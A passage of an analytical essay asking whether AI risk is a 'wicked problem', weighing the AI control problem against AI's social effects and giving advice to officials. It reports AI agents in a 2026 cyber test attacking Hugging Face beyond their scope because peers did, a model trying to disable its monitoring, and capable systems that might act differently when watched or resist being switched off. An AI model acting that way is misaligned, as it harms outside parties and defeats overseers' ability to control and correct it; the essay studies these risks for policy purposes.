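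| 5. Every attempt counts | Yes for a system that could resist correction, no for a weak one. | Partly. A company can withdraw a product, but not undo all its effects. |
| 6. No complete list of solutions | Yes. | Yes. |
| 7. Essentially unique | Partly. Computer security offers methods, but nobody has controlled a system more capable than people in every field. | Partly. Earlier technologies offer lessons, but none could do so many kinds of work. |
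| 8. A symptom of another problem | Yes. Developers may neglect control because they are competing. | Yes. A system trained on biased records may repeat the bias. |
| 9. Many possible explanations | Partly. Records show what a system did, but not always why. | Yes. Unemployment could rise because of AI, trade or interest rates. |
| 10. No right to be wrong | Yes, once people outside the laboratory could be harmed. | Yes. |

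The second problem has nearly all the properties of a wicked problem. The first, control, has fewer. Those that weaken or disappear are mostly the ones that come from disagreement (properties 1, 2, 3 and 9). The properties that give mistakes serious consequences mostly remain, at least for powerful systems, so calling control "less wicked" does not mean it is less dangerous.

Control mostly lacks the third property, because people can agree that it has failed without agreeing on what a good society is. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Großmann (2026) reports in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that METR, which evaluates AI systems, called this a misalignment incident. One agent had written that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that its peers were doing it and they should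 continue.

The fourth property is harder to judge. Suppose engineers tell a system to stop 3,000 times and it always does. They can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. If operators around the world give a million such commands a day, the system could still fail almost 1,000 times daily. The estimate also assumes that the test resembles real use, and a capable system may behave differently when watched. Doker cites tests of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, in which it tried to disable its monitoring in 5% of cases when its goals conflicted with those of its developers. Such a test gives a useful warning, but a result of 0% wouldn't have proved the model safe.

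Großmann adds a proof that, for a sufficiently general kind of computer system, no procedure can correctly decide in every case whether the system meets a given alignment requirement for all possible inputs. This is a worst-case result, and he accepts that engineers can verify some restricted systems. It also doesn't show that alignment is wicked in the usual sense, because the requirement in the proof is precise. The proof describes an undisputed problem whose answer can't always be checked, which has no obvious place in Rittel and Webber's contrast between tame and wicked problems.

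### Controlling each system is not enough

Even if the control problem were solved, AI systems that each did what their owners wanted could still cause harm by interacting. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell, wiping out a trillion dollars of market value in fifteen minutes. They recovered most of the loss over the next twenty. Gabriel and colleagues say that many experts blame automated trading programs, which reacted to one another's sales by selling more. Each program may have done what its owner wanted. An automatic pause in trading broke the cycle, but no single owner could have broken it by controlling its own program better.

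Großmann reports an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Researchers compared single AI systems with organisations of several, all built from models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for its Claude models. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann admits that such studies didn't establish that the individual systems were perfectly aligned. They do show that training each system to behave well doesn't guarantee that a group of them will.

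### Does precision remove the wickedness or just move it?

Leech and colleagues could argue that a problem stops being wicked once somebody states it precisely, because engineers can then test solutions to it. Dobbe and colleagues could reply by quoting Rittel and Webber, who wrote that the formulation of a wicked problem *is* the problem. On this view, a precise version is tame only because somebody has already made the difficult choice of how to formulate it.

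An example from language software supports the reply. Programs often represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. In 2016, researchers published a method for removing sexist associations from these lists. Großmann points out that the method removes the link between "receptionist" and "female" but keeps the link between "queen" and "female". The method is exact, and anyone can check whether a program has followed it, but somebody first had to decide which associations are stereotypes and which are part of a word's meaning.

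Few people would argue about "queen", though. They might argue about "midwife", because nearly all midwives are women, but some people would still call the association a stereotype. So the choice that comes before the precise version can be easy or hard. This suggests dealing with the disagreement by asking whether people with rival views would each accept the precise version as part of what they want.

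Stating the control problem precisely removes most of the wickedness from this part of AI risk. A precise version might require that an authorised operator can halt a system within one second in at least 99.99% of attempts. Someone who wants AGI soon and someone who never wants it could both want this, and neither loses anything by letting engineers work on it, even if they agree about nothing else.

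It hasn't removed all of it, because the requirement doesn't say who should be authorised. A government that uses AI to spy on its opponents could fully meet it. Leech and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they discuss governance, saying that people who prefer democracy and people who prefer a surveillance state would count very different breakthroughs as progress.

Nearly all the difficulty in making AI go well for society lies in choosing a precise version of the problem. An economist might propose a target that statisticians can test, such as AI raising the median income by 2% a year while unemployment stays below 6%. But this target leaves out relationships, which most respondents in the surveys described earlier expected AI to make worse. People who care mainly about relationships would see the government solve a different problem from the one they care about, which Hisschemöller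 and Hoppe call solving the wrong problem.

Philosophers have proposed aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process, to avoid choosing between values. Großmann thinks this is more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but says that people then have to decide what a fair process is. The approach helps if people can agree on a procedure more easily than on an outcome, as voters do when they accept the result of an election they lost, but not if they disagree about who should have a vote. That question arises for AI because AI developed in one country affects people in all the others.

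An agreed version may also go out of date. Großmann describes how AI systems can change the preferences by which people later judge them. If parents today insist that a human teacher mark their children's essays, and the children grow up with software that does it, a survey in twenty years may find that nobody minds. It would be hard to tell whether the software had met the original standard or weakened it. A government could reduce this problem by writing down the standard now and committing to explain any later change.

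Both sides are therefore partly right. A precise version of the problem can be tame, and engineers should work on it. But solving that version doesn't settle how much of the original problem it covers, and the people affected are entitled to dispute that.

### Can anyone learn by trial and error?

Gabriel and colleagues say that nobody can foresee the solution to a wicked problem, so people must solve it "iteratively", by trying things and learning from the results. They cite Rittel and Webber, whose fifth property of wicked problems is that nobody can learn by trial and error. Taken literally, the two accounts imply opposite advice for a company about to release an AI assistant.

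Part of the difference is that Rittel and Webber want planners to go through many rounds of argument before anyone builds a freeway, while Gabriel and colleagues want to learn repeatedly from systems already in use. Rittel and Webber also ruled out trial and error for actions that nobody can undo, whereas a company may be able to withdraw an AI assistant before it does much harm.

Rules could make trial and error possible with AI where it otherwise wouldn't be. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that regulators might need the power to make a developer withdraw a release, as they can with faulty aircraft. They also recommend the aviation industry's practice of reporting and investigating mistakes openly. Such rules work less well when a developer lets people download a model, because nobody can recall all the copies.

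Gabriel and colleagues also mention the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, about controlling technology. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, they depend on it, and it is hard to change. Trial and error works only if the effects show up before then, and a gradual loss of trust between people might not show up in time.

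The most serious limit concerns systems that could stop people from correcting them. Doker contrasts them with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 that learned from Twitter users and soon began to post racist messages. Microsoft switched Tay off, but a much more capable system might resist. Its makers could then learn from the mistake but not repair it.

The case for iteration depends on whether safety improves faster than the danger grows. Suppose a new AI model has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. If companies learn nothing from each release and the risk stays the same, the chance of at least one disaster across fifty models is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If they learn enough from each release to halve the risk of the next, the total chance stays below 2%, however many they release. But lessons from weak models may not carry over to strong ones, and in that case the risk could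 rise with each release.

### Does the label say anything about AI in particular?

Rittel and Webber thought nearly all public policy problems were wicked. Doker cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who says the same of all new technologies, and Pérez-Ortiz writes that wicked problems "show up everywhere". If they are right, calling AI risk wicked does not distinguish it from tax policy or most other policy problems.

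Doker calls AGI a wicked problem to argue that it needs different treatment from existing AI. But many of her examples, such as Tay and biased training data, come from existing AI, which suggests that existing AI is a wicked problem too.

The narrower label "super wicked" might be more informative. Doker writes that nobody had yet applied the theory to AGI and its governance, but Ross Gruetzemacher had already described AI policy as super wicked in 2018. AI shares some of the super wicked features that Levin and colleagues found in climate change. No world authority can regulate it, and some of the people who warn about it are also building it. Dario Amodei, for example, left OpenAI over concerns about safety and now runs Anthropic, one of its main competitors.

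The other two features fit less clearly. Time may be running out, but nobody knows how much is left, and the median expert's forecast for AGI in the last section spanned decades. It is also hard to show that governments discount the future irrationally, since a minister who pays little attention to AGI may think, perhaps correctly, that it is far off.

AI risk differs most from other policy problems in that the technology itself might resist correction, a property that neither list includes. A dam is hard to remove because it is large and people depend on it, but it does not act to prevent its removal. Leech and colleagues describe AI as a technology that can misuse itself. If future systems do resist correction, officials will not have learned to expect it from the label "wicked", because Rittel and Webber's planners faced opposition only from other people.

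### What an official would do differently

Those who call AI a wicked problem offer fairly similar advice. Doker wants rules that governments keep revising, and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new systems under supervision. She wants this work to begin before AGI exists, with international coordination. Gabriel and colleagues want officials to be sceptical of any claim that a system is safe until people have used it, and to measure its effects on society, including on people who don't use it. Those who think the problems can be made precise put more weight on research, standards and tests.

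| View of AI risk | What the official does first | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It is wicked | Consults widely, takes reversible steps and keeps revising them | People go on debating a question that a test could have settled |
| It breaks down into precise problems | Sets targets and pays for research and tests | Systems pass the tests and do harm that nobody thought to measure |
| The precise problems are tame but choosing them isn't | Has people argue about which problems to work on, then gives those to engineers | Whoever chooses first may settle the matter for good |

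The third view fits the evidence best, and officials can reduce its risk by setting a date to reconsider the choice. For example, they might fund work on off switches now while parliament debates who may operate them.

Much of the advice about wicked problems doesn't depend on the label. Drug regulators keep monitoring medicines after approving them because trials can miss rare side effects, even though most people agree on what a medicine should do. Monitoring is needed when there is no final test of a solution, small steps are needed when mistakes can't be undone, and a political decision is needed when values conflict. An official who knows which of these conditions she faces can choose a response without deciding whether the whole problem is wicked.

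### Does calling it wicked excuse doing nothing?

A minister who hears that a problem has no definitive formulation and no final solution might reasonably ask why she should start working on it. Like the water companies in the earlier example, AI companies that don't want regulation could encourage her to delay, because they can keep releasing models while the government discusses what the problem is.

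Doker replies that waiting is the only response the theory rules out. If no complete solution will ever exist, a government that waits for one will wait forever, so it should act on imperfect plans and correct them. This argument is sound but limited, because it gives the minister a reason to act without helping her decide what to do. Rittel and Webber would also remind her that an imperfect law may be hard to undo.

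Großmann makes the opposite accusation, though he does not use the word "wicked". He thinks the belief in a solution causes the delay, because people who expect researchers to solve alignment put off measures that are already needed. He wants governments and companies to make institutions more resilient now. For example, developers and a public office should be ready to respond together if AI agents start to flood the office with applications.

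But Großmann also quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, as saying that people should stop developing AI until someone has solved the alignment problem. If Großmann is right that no general solution is possible, a person who accepts the institute's view of the danger has a reason to stop for good, while someone who thinks the danger is modest has a reason to build resilience and carry on. Both would be acting, and they would differ mainly in how likely they think a catastrophe is.

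Calling AI risk a wicked problem settles none of this, so a minister who cites the label as her reason for waiting still owes the public an explanation of why waiting is safer. She could also adopt a temporary rule, as in the drinking-water case. The rule could require developers to show, before releasing a model, that they can withdraw it. Developers who want to publish their models for anyone to download would object because they could not meet the requirement, and parliament would have to decide whether to exempt them.
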